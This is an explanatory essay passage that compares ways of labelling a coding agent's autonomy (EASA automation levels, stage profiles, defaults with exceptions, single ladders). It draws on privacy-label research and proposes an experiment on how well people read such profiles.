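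The lower levels follow the order of the stages. EASA's March 2024 guidance splits Level 1 into 1A, where the AI augments what a person can do, and 1B, where it helps the person choose a decision or action. At both, the person makes the decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person can see what it is doing and override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B).

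The higher levels therefore depend on supervision, so an agent with the profile 2-2-2-2 could move from Level 2 to Level 3 when its developer stops watching it.

The agent that carries out its developer's own plan (1-1-0-2) did not fit into the order of the other four settings, but it does have a place on the ladder, because Level 2 allows either the person or the system to make the decision. An agent that follows the developer's plan is therefore at the same level as one that chooses the fix and asks her to approve each command, so a colleague can't tell from the level whether anyone on the team chose the fix.

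EASA can accept that loss because it uses the levels to decide which parts of its guidance apply and rates the consequences of a failure separately. Under the 2024 guidance, it would at first accept machine learning only outside the most safety-critical components, even at Levels 1 and 2.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, and it took comments until 12 August.

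### Four ways to shorten the coding agent's table

The developer of the online shop has at least four ways to avoid publishing 24 entries, let alone 72:

| Method | Entry for the shop's agent |
| :--- | :--- |
| Information and action only | Information 2, action 2 (for changes to the code) |
| Ceilings only | 2-2-2-2 |
| Default plus exceptions | 2-2-2-2, but asks before using the web or the database, and needs an approved plan for new features and library updates |
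| Single ladder | Level 2 while someone supervises it, otherwise Level 3 |

Keeping one level for information and one for action reduces the 81 possible profiles to nine. It works better than one might expect. If the information level is the higher of the two early levels, the five settings of the coding agent still get five different descriptions:

| Setting | Full profile | Information | Action |
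| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Chat with pasted code | 0-1-1-0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planning only | 2-2-1-0 | 2 | 0 |
| Approval of each command | 2-2-2-1 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer's own plan | 1-1-0-2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unattended | 2-2-2-2 | 2 | 2 |

The two numbers leave out the person's part in the decision. A developer who chooses every fix and lets the agent make the edits (2-2-0-2) gets the same two numbers as one who leaves everything to the agent. This is a serious omission, because the clearest harm in the operator experiments came when automation moved from analysis to decision. Wickens's two-part version keeps the decision by merging it with action, but then an agent that asks about choices and one that asks about commands can look identical. Three entries, one each for information, decision and action, would avoid both problems.

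The shop's agent can choose a bug fix and edit files on its own, so it has the same ceiling as an unattended agent. One loose permission for one tool sets the entry for all six tools. If the developer adds another approval rule, the ceiling usually stays the same, so the table doesn't reflect the extra caution.

A default with exceptions records everything she set out to record in one sentence, but that sentence has no fixed format. A manager can't sort thirty such sentences, and has to read two of them in full to compare two agents. The list of exceptions can also grow until the default describes almost nothing that the agent does.

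The choice of default matters if someone forgets an exception. Suppose the default is that the agent asks before every command, and the exceptions list what it may do without asking. If the developer leaves out the exception that lets it run any Python program, a colleague will think that someone checks those programs when nobody does. If the default is instead that the agent acts freely, and the exceptions list when it has to ask, an omission makes the agent seem freer than it is. The colleague may then be too careful, which is usually the less harmful mistake.

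A single ladder is the shortest of the four, and it loses the most detail about who does what. Merging levels can also produce misleading names. *Automation framework* (Vajda, 2018) describes a literature review that found 19 distinct levels of automation across many published scales and reduced them to eight. Vajda reduces these to four, accepting that some detail is lost: fully manual, decision support system, human in the loop, and full automation. His "human in the loop" level includes systems that act first and tell the person afterwards, and even systems that decide whether to tell her at all. Many developers would take the phrase to mean that a person approves each action, but on his scale that belongs one level lower, under "decision support system".

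Readers may simplify a scale of levels further. Research on driving automation has found that drivers think in terms of fewer levels than the six official ones, and that manufacturers' different names for equivalent functions can give drivers false expectations.

### What privacy labels suggest about readers

The closest evidence on reading such tables comes from research on privacy policies, which also describe what a system may do without asking people again. Kelley, Bresee and colleagues (2009) designed a privacy label modelled partly on nutrition labels. They refined it with two focus groups, then tested it in a laboratory with 24 people. Participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than with ordinary policies, and they liked using it more.

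The study of 24 people was small, but Kelley and other colleagues followed it up in 2010 with an online study of 764. They compared three standardised formats (the full label, a shorter table and a short text) with two existing ones, full written policies and layered policies, which put a brief summary before the full text. The standardised formats improved both accuracy and speed. One of them was text, so the benefit may come from consistent wording and order as much as from the grid.

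*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, another online experiment, had less encouraging results. It tested 749 internet users on ordinary policies from six companies, layered versions, and standardised reports in short bullet points. People could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any format. They were faster with layered policies than with ordinary ones, but less accurate. The bulleted reports helped with the harder questions. People did not give better answers when policies had better readability scores.

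Given the result for layered policies, some readers who see a short profile in front of a detailed table will probably answer from the profile and never open the table, even when the profile doesn't contain the answer. For the shop's agent, someone who sees only 2-2-2-2 might wrongly conclude that it can change customer orders without approval.

Labels can also work less well outside an experiment. Apple added privacy labels to its app store in 2020, and researchers have found them ineffective, partly because they are complex, poorly laid out and use confusing terms. "Information analysis" and "decision selection" may be no clearer to a new employee, who would probably find "works out the cause" and "chooses the fix" easier to understand.

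Privacy labels are an imperfect guide because most of their readers are consumers with little reason to study them. A developer who would be blamed if an agent deleted a database has more reason to read carefully, but her task is also harder because an agent's permissions depend on conditions and can change during use.

### An experiment on agent profiles

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people can read an autonomy profile for a language-model agent. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could recruit people who use agents at work and randomly assign each person one of four formats: a stage profile with a key, a single level with its definition, a default with exceptions, or the table of 24 entries. All four would describe the same agents, including the shop's agent and the one that carries out its developer's plan.

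The participants would then answer practical questions, such as whether an agent can change the code without anyone's approval, who chooses how to build a new feature, and which of two agents could send information to an outside website without asking. Each question needs a "can't tell from this" option, because that is the correct answer for some formats and because a short label does less harm if its readers know what it leaves out.

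The scoring should distinguish people who wrongly expect the agent to ask from people who wrongly expect it not to ask. Accuracy and speed also need separate scores, since the layered privacy policies improved one and worsened the other. With a single question and the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 70% to 80% correct would take about 290 people per format, or about 1,160 across the four formats. Asking each person several questions would allow a smaller sample, while comparing every pair of formats would need a larger one.

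A study could ask half the participants to answer again a week later without the key. A manager looking through a list of thirty agents won't have the definitions open each time, and a single level is most likely to work better than a stage-by-level table in that situation.

A second version should use profiles written by ordinary developers from the agents' settings, because readers in a real company will rely on profiles that contain developers' mistakes. If a developer gets each level right 90% of the time and her errors are independent, she will get all four levels of a profile right about 66% of the time, but all 24 entries of the longer table only about 8% of the time. A longer description could therefore be less useful than a short one even if readers make no mistakes of their own.

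The stage profile would justify its extra length if its readers were clearly better at telling who makes the decisions than readers given a single level, and no worse at telling whether the agent can change the code.
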